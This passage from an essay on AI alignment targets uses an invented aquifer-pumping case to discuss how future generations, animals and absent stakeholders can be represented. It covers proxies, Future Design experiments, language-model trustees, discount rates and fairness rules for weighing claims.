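Good records make a consultation easier to trust. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code for creating the constitution, so outsiders can recalculate which statements should have passed. OpenAI also published its data and said that it had rejected some proposals. A company should also be able to show how it handled each objection. For example, if a well owner said she had only one metre of water above her pump, an auditor should be able to find that figure in the agent's data, along with either a pumping plan that took it into account or a written reason why none did.

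## Representing future people and others who cannot be asked

The water company in the invented case can't consult people who will be born in thirty years. They have no voice or vote, and they don't have preferences yet. They will certainly need water, but they may or may not want lawns, a fish farm, or a town that kept its bills low and spent the money on schools.

Future people can only be represented by a proxy, meaning a person, body or model that represents people who cannot speak for themselves. Parents and lawyers often act as proxies for small children. But a child already exists, a doctor can examine her, and when she grows up she can sue a guardian who spent her inheritance. A proxy for future people has no such client, and the decisions it tries to influence also affect which people will exist.

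### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in the 1980s. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the argument in general terms. It applies to the invented case if the company compares plan C, which keeps the aquifer level, with plan B, which saves each customer $7 a year and lets the water fall:

1. Every person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If their parents had conceived a month later, or even a second later, they would very probably have had a different child.
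2. Changes in daily life alter the timing of conceptions. A plan that affects bills, jobs and building work across a district will gradually affect who meets whom and when they have children.
3. Many of the people born under plan B would therefore never exist under plan C, and after enough time this is true of nearly everyone.
4. Suppose these people have lives worth living despite the low water. Plan B has not made them worse off, because under plan C they would have had no life at all.
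5. A choice is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Philosophers call this the person-affecting intuition.
6. So plan B does nothing wrong to these people, however little water it leaves them.

Most people find the conclusion hard to believe. Parfit gave the example of a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. He thought such a large fall in quality of life must give the community some moral reason to conserve, even though it is hard to name anyone the depletion harms.

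The argument doesn't cover everyone who will live above the aquifer in fifty years. In a real town, some of them would be children today, and plan B would leave them with less water in old age. A proxy for everyone else needs an answer to the argument, because the answer determines what the proxy should defend.

### What each reply asks of a proxy

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. It is easiest to accept in private life, since hardly anyone thinks a couple did wrong by having a child together when each could have found a partner with better genes. If it also holds for decisions about aquifers, a proxy has almost nothing to do except speak for people who are already alive and object to any plan so bad that people born under it would have lives not worth living.

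A more common approach is to give up step 5 and judge a choice by how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. The proxy can then compare the residents under plan B with the residents under plan C, even though they are different people. But if the proxy simply adds up well-being, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can have a higher total than a smaller population that lives well, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Such a proxy might choose a crowded town on rationed water over a comfortable one. Its instructions would have to specify how to treat population size, and some philosophers combine this approach with person-affecting values to avoid the problem.

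Others accept step 5 but hold that a choice can be bad for someone even if it doesn't leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On one version of this view, everyone is owed a decent minimum, and a company wrongs a child if its plan leaves her without clean water, even if she would not have existed without that plan. The proxy then has to defend the minimum and doesn't need to compare her life with anyone else's.

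The argument may also be wrong to treat future people as particular individuals. A school that burns its library harms next year's pupils, even though nobody knows who will enrol. A proxy who takes this view represents whoever lives above the aquifer, much as a lawyer can represent a company whose shareholders change every day.

A more technical reply is that the proxy can compare people's prospects at the time of the decision. When the company chooses, any particular possible person has a minuscule chance of ever being born, and that chance is about the same under both plans. Plan B therefore doesn't improve that person's chance of existing, but it does make their life worse if they are born. This reply works for only some non-identity cases.

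Philosophers who think the wrong lies in the decision-maker's attitude would give a proxy a different job. On this view, a company that drains an aquifer without considering future people is careless, whether or not it makes any particular person worse off. The proxy would examine how the managers decided, including whether anyone read the fifty-year forecast.

These differences can change which plan a proxy supports. If the water falls under plan B but every household still has enough, a proxy that defends a minimum has no objection, but one that compares well-being may still prefer plan C. Whoever appoints the proxy should therefore say which job it has before anyone argues about its verdict on a particular plan.

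### A guardian with legal powers

Wales has a public official, the Future Generations Commissioner, to represent future people. Under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the commissioner can review how far a public body considers the long-term effects of its actions, so that people born later will still be able to meet their own needs. The commissioner can require the body to provide relevant information, unless another law forbids it, and can then make recommendations.

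The recommendations have some legal force. Section 22 of the Act requires the public body to take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it is satisfied that there is a good reason not to or it chooses a different course. The body judges for itself whether its reason is good, so it can refuse if it is determined to.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales explains that a review by the commissioner can't overturn a decision a body has already made, and that the commissioner can't intervene in planning decisions. The office also has no power to punish anyone. The commissioner notes that the Welsh commissioners for children and older people can help the people they represent seek formal remedies, including in court. Future generations are the least able of the three groups to go to court, but their commissioner can only promote the principle of sustainable development, give advice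 and make recommendations.

One of these reviews examined how the Welsh Government itself applies the Act. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales asked the government to report its progress on a plan alongside its annual report, and worked with it on a self-assessment tool for organisations. These measures may well improve how officials think about the long term, but they wouldn't prevent a particular action, such as running a pump.

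In the invented case, a commissioner with these powers could review the water company only if it were a public body. The commissioner could then ask why the company preferred plan B and recommend plan C, but could not cancel the contracts for plan B once the company had signed them, which makes these powers a poor fit for an aquifer that takes two centuries to refill.

There is a case for this weakness, though, because a commissioner with a veto could overrule elected councils on behalf of people who can never confirm that they agree. A reasonable compromise would be a power to delay an irreversible decision while the body making it answers in public. The present generation would lose some time, but people whom voters can remove would still make the final decision.

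### Citizens who speak as future residents

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed a different kind of proxy, under the name Future Design. Some participants in a decision play an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the rest on behalf of people who will live later.

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested this with students at a Japanese university. They arranged the students in chains of five "generations", each a group of three who had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to divide the one they chose. In the first generation, option A paid the group 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both options by 900 yen for every later group, while choosing B left them unchanged. If every group chose B, each would get 2,700 yen, but if every group chose A, the fourth would get 900 yen and the fifth would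 get nothing.

In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one student in each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later. That student's pay still depended on what the present group chose and how it shared the money. Groups with such a negotiator chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60 per cent), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28 per cent) for groups without one.

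The negotiators also changed other people's minds. In their groups, 36 of the 67 ordinary members whose final view was clear supported option B, compared with 21 of 75 students in the chains without negotiators. Negotiators helped mainly in groups with at least one member whom a questionnaire had not classed as prosocial (inclined to share fairly with others). None of the 9 such groups without a negotiator chose option B, compared with 13 of the 21 that had one. When all three members were prosocial, the negotiator made no significant difference.

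Later groups in a chain inherit every earlier mistake, so the share of good choices makes the result look better than it is. Only one of the seven chains with negotiators chose option B all five times. Based on the published choices, a sixth group in these chains would have been offered an average of 1,800 yen under option A, compared with 360 yen in the chains without negotiators. That is five times as much, but half of what the first group was offered.

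The experiment was also small, and its main test treated the 60 groups as independent, although each group could see what the earlier ones in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt obliged to do what their professors seemed to want, and that the students could see later participants in the waiting room. A more basic limit is that every negotiator knew that later groups wanted money. The experiment therefore shows that giving someone the role can increase concern for later people, but not that the person would know what those people need.

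Several Japanese towns have tried Future Design on real decisions. In Yahaba, residents worked on a plan running to 2060 in two groups, one representing the present generation and one representing a future generation (Japan Economic Foundation, *Future Design*). Hara, Ikenaga and Arai tried the method with municipal policymakers (*Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, 2025), who are more like the people who would write the pumping agent's instructions than residents are.

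The study most like the invented case is *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent a questionnaire about water charges to 2,000 households in the city of Suita and received 696 valid replies. People answered first as themselves, then read two pages about Future Design and answered again as if they were living in 2050. On a scale from 1 (definitely willing to pay more) to 5 (definitely unwilling), the average fell from 2.98 to 2.54.

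The amount they would accept rose only slightly, from an extra 29.8 per cent to an extra 32.9 per cent among the 201 people with usable answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who imagines looking back from 2050 can easily approve of a bill she imagines having paid long ago. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers because the instructions seemed to invite it.

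A randomised survey avoids the second problem. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a random half of their Taiwanese respondents to imagine themselves as future people. They found that this raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent, though nobody had to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also report less encouraging results from earlier studies. In Bangladesh the method worked in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another study found that it didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

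A manager can also use the method alone. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, asked each participant to take the next generation's position before deciding as a member of the present one. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made participants 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option. The evidence is good enough for whoever writes an alignment target to spend an afternoon on the exercise, but too weak to justify making it the only protection future residents have.

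### A language model as trustee

A developer might instead ask a language model to speak for absent people. The model could read every groundwater survey and would have no financial stake in the price of water. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested something close to this, using a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the people she represents would vote, while a trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for them. The politician Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them this kind of judgement.

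The researchers used GPT-4o to create profiles of 100 imaginary American voters. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) vote on fifteen policies on behalf of each voter. Ten policies concerned contested issues, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. The other five concerned issues on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. The researchers also worded each policy the opposite way, to check that a model wasn't just inclined to say yes.

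As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes or a no would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores like this:

U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

They calculated U(no) in the same way, and the higher total decided the vote. When α is 1, every period counts equally, and a smaller α gives the distant future less weight. Suppose yes scores 40, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 across six periods, while no scores 50 in each. Yes wins by 350 to 300 when α is 1, but no wins by about 98 to 90 when α is 0.5. How far to discount the future is a question about weighing claims. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

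To measure bias, they asked each model for its own view of every policy without mentioning a voter. On contested policies, the trustee's votes moved towards that default view when long-term interests had most of the weight:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
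| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 per cent among delegates to 92 per cent among trustees. The shift varied widely between groups. Agreement with the model's view on contested policies rose from 19 to 62 per cent for Republican profiles but fell from 92 to 86 per cent for Democratic ones. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent for people earning under $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

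On policies where experts agree, trustees usually voted with the experts more often, though GPT-4o mini did so less often. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between a trustee's better-informed decisions on settled questions and the risk that it imposes its own opinions on unsettled ones. But the models' own views nearly always matched the experts' on the settled policies, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees used good judgement or just showed the same drift towards the default.

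All four models are now old, and no real voter checked whether a trustee had served her well. The two larger models shifted more than the smaller ones, so there is little reason to assume that more capable models will avoid the problem.

The study also covers existing people, and its trustee estimates what is good for a voter over her own next thirty years. In the invented case, a trustee for a forty-year-old customer would stop counting when she turned seventy, so the water level after that would not affect its estimate. A developer could ask the model to consider future residents instead, but then there would be no delegate to compare it with. The researchers could detect the drift only because they had an estimate of what each voter would have said. If a model is biased toward certain views about how people ought to live in fifty years, it could attribute those views to the future residents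 and nobody could tell.

### Rivers and animals

Legal systems have some experience representing those who can't speak for themselves. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Morris and Peng compare attempts to represent nature and ask why some lasted. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave two people a statutory duty to speak for it. A port obtained consent for dredging in 2025 and the work went ahead, but the people who decided on the consent had to deal with the river's legal standing.

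In the same year, a state high court in India declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons and appointed serving government officials as their guardians. These officials belonged to the same administration that had failed for decades to control the rivers' pollution. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later, partly because it was unclear who would be liable for harm the rivers caused.

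Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets any person or community go to court on nature's behalf, rather than relying on a single guardian. Courts upheld nature's rights in nine of at least twelve cases up to 2016. Having many possible representatives makes it harder for a government to control them, but those who come forward may disagree about what nature needs.

A guardian for a river doesn't necessarily protect individual animals, since the guardian could approve a cull to keep the river healthy. Animals are in some ways easier to represent than future people, because they exist now and their behaviour is evidence of what they want. For example, a researcher can offer a hen two kinds of floor and see which she chooses.

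Morris and Peng argue that the main methods of training AI leave animals out because they aim only at human preferences. This is a little too strong, since raters can care about animals as they can about other outsiders, but animals then depend entirely on the raters' sympathy. Morris and Peng propose adding environmental data to the training feedback, such as measurements of pollution and limits on freshwater use. They admit that someone would still have to make value judgements to combine these into a single score, and they have not built such a system.

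Animals are easy to leave out, even from a careful list. In the invented case, the company considered the anglers downstream but not the fish.

### Who checks the proxy

Unlike a client with a lawyer, future people can't dismiss a proxy who serves them badly, and the proxy may not stay loyal without that threat. Of the 33 student negotiators whose final view was clear, 10 ended up supporting option A, which paid them more and took money from the people they were supposed to represent.

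Whoever appoints the proxy may also have their own interests. The Welsh Ministers appoint the commissioner who reviews their work. Suita's waterworks bureau, which had recently raised its charges twice, helped run the survey there. The University of Osaka's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations (IFGs)* (2025) presents the method as a way to build consensus on water policy. The researchers may be right that the pipes need more funding, but a company that wants higher charges could use the same method to persuade its customers while claiming to represent future residents.

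A language model's developer sets its default opinions and can change them in an update. Fulay and colleagues warn that if trustee-like systems become common, model providers will hold a great deal of power over decisions. If many water companies used the same model as a proxy, they could all make the same mistake about the future, and no plan would look unusual enough for anyone to question.

If present people could dismiss a proxy for future people whenever they disliked its advice, the proxy would soon learn to recommend only small sacrifices from them, which would defeat its purpose. Judges face a similar conflict, and many countries protect them from dismissal except for misconduct but require them to give reasons for their decisions. The proxy could work on the same terms.

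Some of the proxy's claims are easy to check. If it predicts that the aquifer will fall by two metres in five years, an engineer can measure the level then. Its claims about what future people will value can't be tested this way, so it should state them separately and make as few as possible. "They will need water" is a safe claim, while "they would rather have water than good schools" is mostly a guess. Two proxies with different appointers, working from the same survey, would help to show which claims are guesses.

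If somebody keeps a record, a girl born in ten years will be able to read, at twenty, what a proxy said on her behalf before she was born. She won't be able to undo the decision, but she can object to the reappointment of a proxy who served her badly.

### Values that change

A proxy that is too weak may leave future people with nothing. An alignment target can also fail them by being too rigid, if it keeps applying today's values after people have changed their minds. A target written in 1900 would have contained views about women and empire that few people would now want an AI system to enforce.

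Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk with a mathematical model of people and their personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, based on her past behaviour, and its influence pulls her towards that picture. Meanwhile, society changes and she tries to adapt. For one user in a society that changes at a steady speed *v*, the distance between her values and the ones that suit her surroundings settles at

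lag = *v* × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull (unrelated to the α in the voting study), λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her, and *w* is how quickly she learns from the world. With *w* at 0.05 and no assistant, the lag is 20*v*. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1, the model's standard settings, doubles the lag to 40*v*. Raising α to 0.5 increases it to 120*v*. Raising λ to 0.5 instead, so that the assistant updates five times as fast, reduces the lag from 40*v* to 24*v*.

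Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. After a sudden change in society, users with a strongly aligned assistant took longer to recover, and after an extreme change they could remain stuck. They kept using the assistant because it still agreed with them. When institutions follow public opinion, this delay slows the whole society. Tomašev and colleagues also found that values set centrally by a developer pull different communities towards each other, even when the communities have little influence on one another.

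Much of this follows from the assumptions, since an assistant that pulls people towards their past will slow their change. The model also assumes that people do better when their values fit their surroundings, but if a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that slowed the change would do some good. The model shows how strongly the result depends on the speed of updating, but it has not been fitted to data about real people.

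Its suggested remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant pulls less and updates faster when its user falls behind a changing world. This requires the assistant to recognise that the world has changed permanently, but people often disagree about whether it has.

### Revision as a form of representation

If later people can change the target, nobody today has to guess all their values correctly. A revisable target can represent future people in a modest way, by leaving decisions to them. It suits questions on which a proxy would mostly be guessing, such as how a town should divide its water between gardens and farms.

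Frequent updates aren't enough, because they may only follow what pleases people now. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that preference training relies on immediate satisfaction and misses harms that build up slowly. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first and then gradually lost some of their expertise. A developer could retrain such a system every week on the doctors' ratings without noticing the loss. The people who later needed to correct the system might also lack some of the knowledge to do so.

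Denton and colleagues focus mainly on users, but ratings miss slow harm to outsiders too. A review of the pumping agent's target should therefore start from measurements of the aquifer. Reviews should take place on fixed dates, or earlier if the water level falls faster than predicted.

Revision can also make things worse for future people. In one of the chains with negotiators, four groups in a row gave up money for the sake of later groups, but the fifth took the larger sum. A water company could likewise adopt a target that protects future residents, then drop it in the first dry summer. Making protections harder to remove than to add would reduce this risk, though it would also bind later people a little more. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for something as basic as a water supply, but much less so for a contested view about how people should live.

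Under plan B, residents in fifty years could rewrite every line of the agent's target, but that would not refill the aquifer. Plan C would let them choose whether to keep the water level where it is or draw it down for reasons of their own.

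## Weighing the claims against each other

Even a reliable proxy can only report that future residents will need the aquifer. Someone still has to decide how much their loss counts against a customer's lower bill. The pumping agent compares plans every day with nobody to ask, so its alignment target needs a rule for weighing that loss against the savings.

The table gives invented figures for the three plans in the water case, replacing the yearly costs used earlier. The figures are in euros per person over a plan's whole life, compared with how the company pumps today. Each well household counts as one person.

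| Plan | 100,000 customers | 2,000 well households | 100,000 future residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheapest boreholes | +100 | −3,000 | −200 |
| B: same pumping, spread out | +70 | −500 | −50 |
| C: spread out, and less of it | +20 | 0 | 0 |

No well runs dry under plan B, but the households pay more to lift water from a greater depth. The future residents' losses come fifty years from now. These losses are estimated by comparing whoever lives there under each plan, which sets aside the non-identity problem.

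### Rules for ranking the plans

The simplest rule adds up everyone's welfare and picks the plan with the highest total:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here *w* is the welfare of each of *n* people, and for now a euro counts as one unit of welfare. The rule counts every loss, but enough small gains can outweigh any loss. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes the difficulty that, if we add up harms, some number of moderate headaches is worse than a premature death. Under plan A, the gains of 30 customers cancel one household's loss of €3,000.

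A rule that gives priority to the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarian, passes each person's welfare through a curve before adding:

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The curve *f* rises more slowly as welfare increases, so a unit of welfare counts for more when someone has little. Suppose everyone in the invented case starts at 5,000 and *f* is the natural logarithm, scaled so that a tiny change at 5,000 counts at its actual size. A customer's gain of 100 then counts as 99, a household's loss of 500 as 527, and its loss of 3,000 as 4,581.

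How sharply the curve should bend is a matter of judgement. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, describes a helpful thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun. Someone with £100,000 loses £40,000, but three quarters of it disappears on the way to someone with £20,000. Anyone who thinks the result is neither better nor worse than before is using a curve that bends slightly more than the logarithm. A utilitarian can also use such a curve for money, because an extra pound does less for a rich person, while a prioritarian applies it to welfare itself.

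Maximin goes further and considers only the person who is worst off:

V = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

If everyone starts at 5,000, plan A leaves the well households at 2,000, plan B leaves them at 4,500, and plan C leaves nobody below 5,000, so maximin picks C. But maximin depends on where people end up, not on how much they lose. If some customers started at 3,000, they would be the worst off under plans B and C, and maximin would pick B because it cuts their bills more.

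A cap on harm keeps the total but rules out some plans beforehand:

maximise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, provided that nobody loses more than H

If H is €500, the cap rules out plan A and barely allows plan B. The cap has to apply to each household separately, because an average loss of €500 could mean that 100 households lose €10,000 each and the other 1,900 lose nothing.

### Who counts matters more than the rule

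The next table applies the four rules to different groups. The totals are in millions of euros.

| Who counts | Total for A, B, C | Sum | Priority | Maximin | Cap of €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 10, 7, 2 | A | A | A | A |
| Customers and well households | 4, 6, 2 | B | B | C | B |
| Everyone | −16, 1, 2 | C | C | C | C |
| Everyone, with future losses discounted at 3% a year | −0.6, 4.9, 2 | B | B | C | B |

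If only the customers count, plan A wins under all four rules, including the two that people usually recommend for protecting the vulnerable. A cap can't protect a household left out of the calculation. Adding 2,000 households, which roughly corresponds to moving from direct alignment to social alignment, changes the winner under every rule. Switching between the sum, the priority rule and the cap never changes the winner in this example, but switching to maximin does once the well households count, because plan C then wins.

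The choice of rule would matter more with other numbers. But a developer could easily spend months choosing a rule and then apply it only to the people in its customer database. The discount rate deserves as much attention as the rule, because a high rate can leave future people with almost no weight even after the developer has decided to count them.

### Discounting the future

Discounting at a rate *r* multiplies a loss *t* years away by 1 / (1 + r)ᵗ. At 3 per cent over fifty years the multiplier is about 0.23, so a future resident's loss of €200 counts as €46. Plans B and C tie at about 0.45 per cent, with B winning at higher rates and C at lower ones. Once the well households count, plan A can't win at any discount rate, because it falls behind plan B even if future residents count for nothing.

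Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. Together they give a reason to discount money, because a euro will matter less to people in fifty years if they are much richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight of people's *welfare* simply because it comes later. If the figures in the table already measure welfare, only δ should apply, apart from any allowance for risk.

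The UK government's standard discount rate is 3.5 per cent. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, published in June 2026, divides this into 2 per cent for growth, 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe and 0.5 per cent for pure time preference. HM Treasury (2025), the finance ministry, commissioned this independent review of the rate in its Green Book, which guides officials in comparing policies. The Green Book uses lower rates beyond thirty years, and officials also test very long projects with δ at zero.

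At 0.5 per cent, plan B beats plan C in the invented case by €2.1 million to €2.0 million. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used a δ of 0.1 per cent, which allowed only for the risk of extinction, and at that rate plan C wins. Greaves attributes the disagreement between Stern and William Nordhaus over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to their overall discount rates, 1.4 and 5 per cent respectively.

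Governments also change their official discount rates. In 2023, US guidance replaced rates of 7 and 3 per cent with a single rate of 2 per cent, as the research network EDGI recounts in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The next administration rescinded the new guidance in January 2025, and Kenkel notes that it brought back the 2003 version. A loss of €1,000 fifty years from now counts as €34 today at 7 per cent and €372 at 2 per cent. An alignment target that adopts the official rate could therefore change a great deal after an election.

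### Whether time alone should reduce a person's weight

The basic case against pure time preference is impartiality. Curing a headache seems worth the same in any year if nothing else differs. Greaves adds an argument from the Pareto principle that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly happier in the next, while everyone else's life would go equally well. The later life should be the better outcome, but a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) can make it worse. Applied to the past, the same δ also makes a death in 1900 worse than a death today.

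Pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. According to Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a rate of 3 per cent a year gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's. Few people who accept that rate for distant strangers would accept those weights for their own family.

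Defenders of a positive rate reply that morality lets people favour those close to them. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, examines a version in which concern declines as family relatedness does. That version is plausible for a parent deciding how much to save, but much less so for a water company, which has no family ties to the people it serves. A critic can also accept that people may favour their families and still deny that a stranger's welfare is worth less because it comes later.

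Another defence is that impartiality would require too much sacrifice. Kenneth Arrow calculated that under some plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save over two thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer. Others blame the assumptions, since a larger η or faster technical progress lowers the figure. In the invented case the sacrifice is small, because plan C costs each customer €50 more than plan B.

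Some economists worry that undiscounted welfare may not add up to a definite total if the future is infinite. Partha Dasgupta answers that an arbitrarily small δ fixes this, so the problem does not support a rate as high as 0.5 per cent. Another argument is that a democratic government should discount the future because its voters do. But voters' impatience about their own lives does little to show how they may treat other people, and future residents don't vote.

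The research centre CETEx asked the UK review to set pure time preference to zero. This seems right for a loss that falls on identifiable needs such as water. Plan C can still lose, because there can be good reasons to give a distant loss less weight. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the town will permanently stop needing the aquifer, the chance that it still needs the water in fifty years is about 61 per cent, and plan B wins by about €3 million to €2 million. Entering that risk separately, instead of hiding it inside a discount rate, lets an engineer dispute it.

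Being unsure about the right rate also favours a lower one. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the multipliers rather than the rates. If 0 and 3 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average multiplier over fifty years is about 0.61, which corresponds to a rate of just under 1 per cent. Over the two centuries the invented aquifer takes to refill, the same method gives a rate of about 0.35 per cent.

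### What compensation would cost under plan B

Plan B would cost the well households €1 million and the future residents €5 million. If the company set aside the full €6 million today, each customer would lose €60 of their €70 gain. The remaining €10 is half of what plan C gives them without harming anyone.

The result changes if the money can grow. At a return of 3 per cent a year after inflation, €1.14 million invested today becomes €5 million in fifty years. Compensating everybody would then cost about €2.14 million, or €21 per customer, leaving each customer about €49. Plan A fails even this generous test, because compensating for its losses would take €10.6 million and the customers gain only €10 million.

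This is a better argument for discounting money than impatience is, but it works only if somebody creates the fund. Economists often apply the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, which a plan passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Plan B passes this test at 3 per cent even if future residents receive no compensation. An alignment target that uses a market return as its discount rate should also require that compensation be paid.

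The fund must earn at least 0.45 per cent a year for plan B to leave customers better off than plan C, and it must last fifty years despite pressure to spend it. Money must also be an adequate substitute for the loss. It can pay for a deeper borehole, but that won't help if there is no water left to reach.

### Satisfying claims in proportion to their strength

Suppose the company will put only €3 million towards losses of €6 million. The philosopher John Broome has a theory of fairness for cases like this. On his account, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. It can come from need, a right or a debt of gratitude, among other things. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so that

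sᵢ / cᵢ is the same for everyone,

where *c* is the strength of a person's claim and *s* is how much of the good they get. If the size of a loss sets the strength of a claim, the €3 million fund pays each well household €250 and sets aside €25 for each future resident.

Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. Piller stresses in *Treating Broome Fairly* that giving people with equal claims nothing would also be perfectly fair. Broome avoids recommending this by adding a separate requirement to satisfy claims, which can outweigh fairness. His fairness rule is therefore a good way to divide a fund, but it isn't enough to settle which pumping plan to use or how large the fund should be.

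Some goods can't be divided. If the company has one drilling crew and two households need it this week, Broome would often hold a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, write the chances as

pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

When there are several places, the lottery runs again among the people who are left. Suppose the crew can visit two of three households, whose claims have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. The household with the strongest claim has a 50 per cent chance of winning the first draw and an 85 per cent chance of a visit overall. The household with the weakest claim has a 42 per cent chance overall, whereas a ranking would always leave it out.

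Brad Hooker objects that a lottery is absurd when claims are very unequal. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, giving him even a one in a thousand chance of getting it seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery here. A lottery is a fair procedure, but it risks a very unfair outcome if the weaker claim wins, and when claims are this unequal, that risk outweighs the fairness of the procedure. When claims are nearly equal, Broome's view is much more attractive than Hooker's, which would always send the crew to the slightly needier household.

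Jain and colleagues think AI strengthens the case for lotteries. A model's estimate of someone's claim may be wrong, and if many organisations use the same model, they will all turn away the same people. A household whose well the model misjudges could come last in every queue. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* makes a similar case for some randomness in AI systems. A lottery is suitable for setting the order of repairs, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether a household loses its water so that customers can save €30.

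### Alignment as a choice among impacts

The rules so far need a table of effects, and the developer of a general-purpose model has nothing like one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to estimate the effects from people's choices and then apply rules like these to a model.

The method assumes that the model chooses between two options at a time, and that each option has a list of features, such as money saved or water left in the ground. Each person has a list of weights, θ, one for each feature. Her utility from an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. She is more likely to choose the option with higher utility, with the probability given by the same formula that preference training uses. The designer also has to know roughly which questions the model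 will face.

For each question, take the difference in features between the two options, α, and the model's probability *p* of picking the first one. The model's impact is

ψ = the average of α × (p − ½) over all questions

and a person's welfare is her weights multiplied by this impact, θ · ψ. A score of zero means that the model serves her no better than a coin toss.

Under these assumptions, everyone's welfare depends only on the short list of numbers in ψ, even though a model may have billions of parameters. The achievable impacts form a convex shape, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Finding the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, which mathematicians have known how to solve for decades.

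According to the paper, a model given standard preference training has the same impact as picking a rater at random for each question and following her choice, provided the training questions resemble the ones the model later faces. Suppose raters are drawn from the customers and well households in proportion to their numbers, and all of them vote firmly for their own interests. The model then picks plan A over plan B 98 per cent of the time, although plan B's total for the two groups is €2 million higher. Customers who barely care may waver, which lowers the percentage, but a household's preference counts for at most one vote, however much it stands to lose.

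Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random participant can capture an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. This is the well owners' position.

To limit harm, the designer sets a floor *b* for each person and looks for the highest total with θ · ψ ≥ b for everyone. The solution is the same as maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. Floors for groups work the same way, using the group's average preferences, but they can hide a badly harmed member, just as an average loss can. Another version lets a person lose something if society gains enough in comparison.

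Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to four sets of real choices. The table shows how often the model of people's weights predicted choices that were not used to fit it, and how much welfare is lost by following a random participant instead of maximising the total.

| Domain | Participants chose between | Correct predictions | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 87.8% | 15.7% |
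| Model answers | Two responses from a language model | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | Two recipients of donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Two groups of characters | 60.1% | 41.8% |

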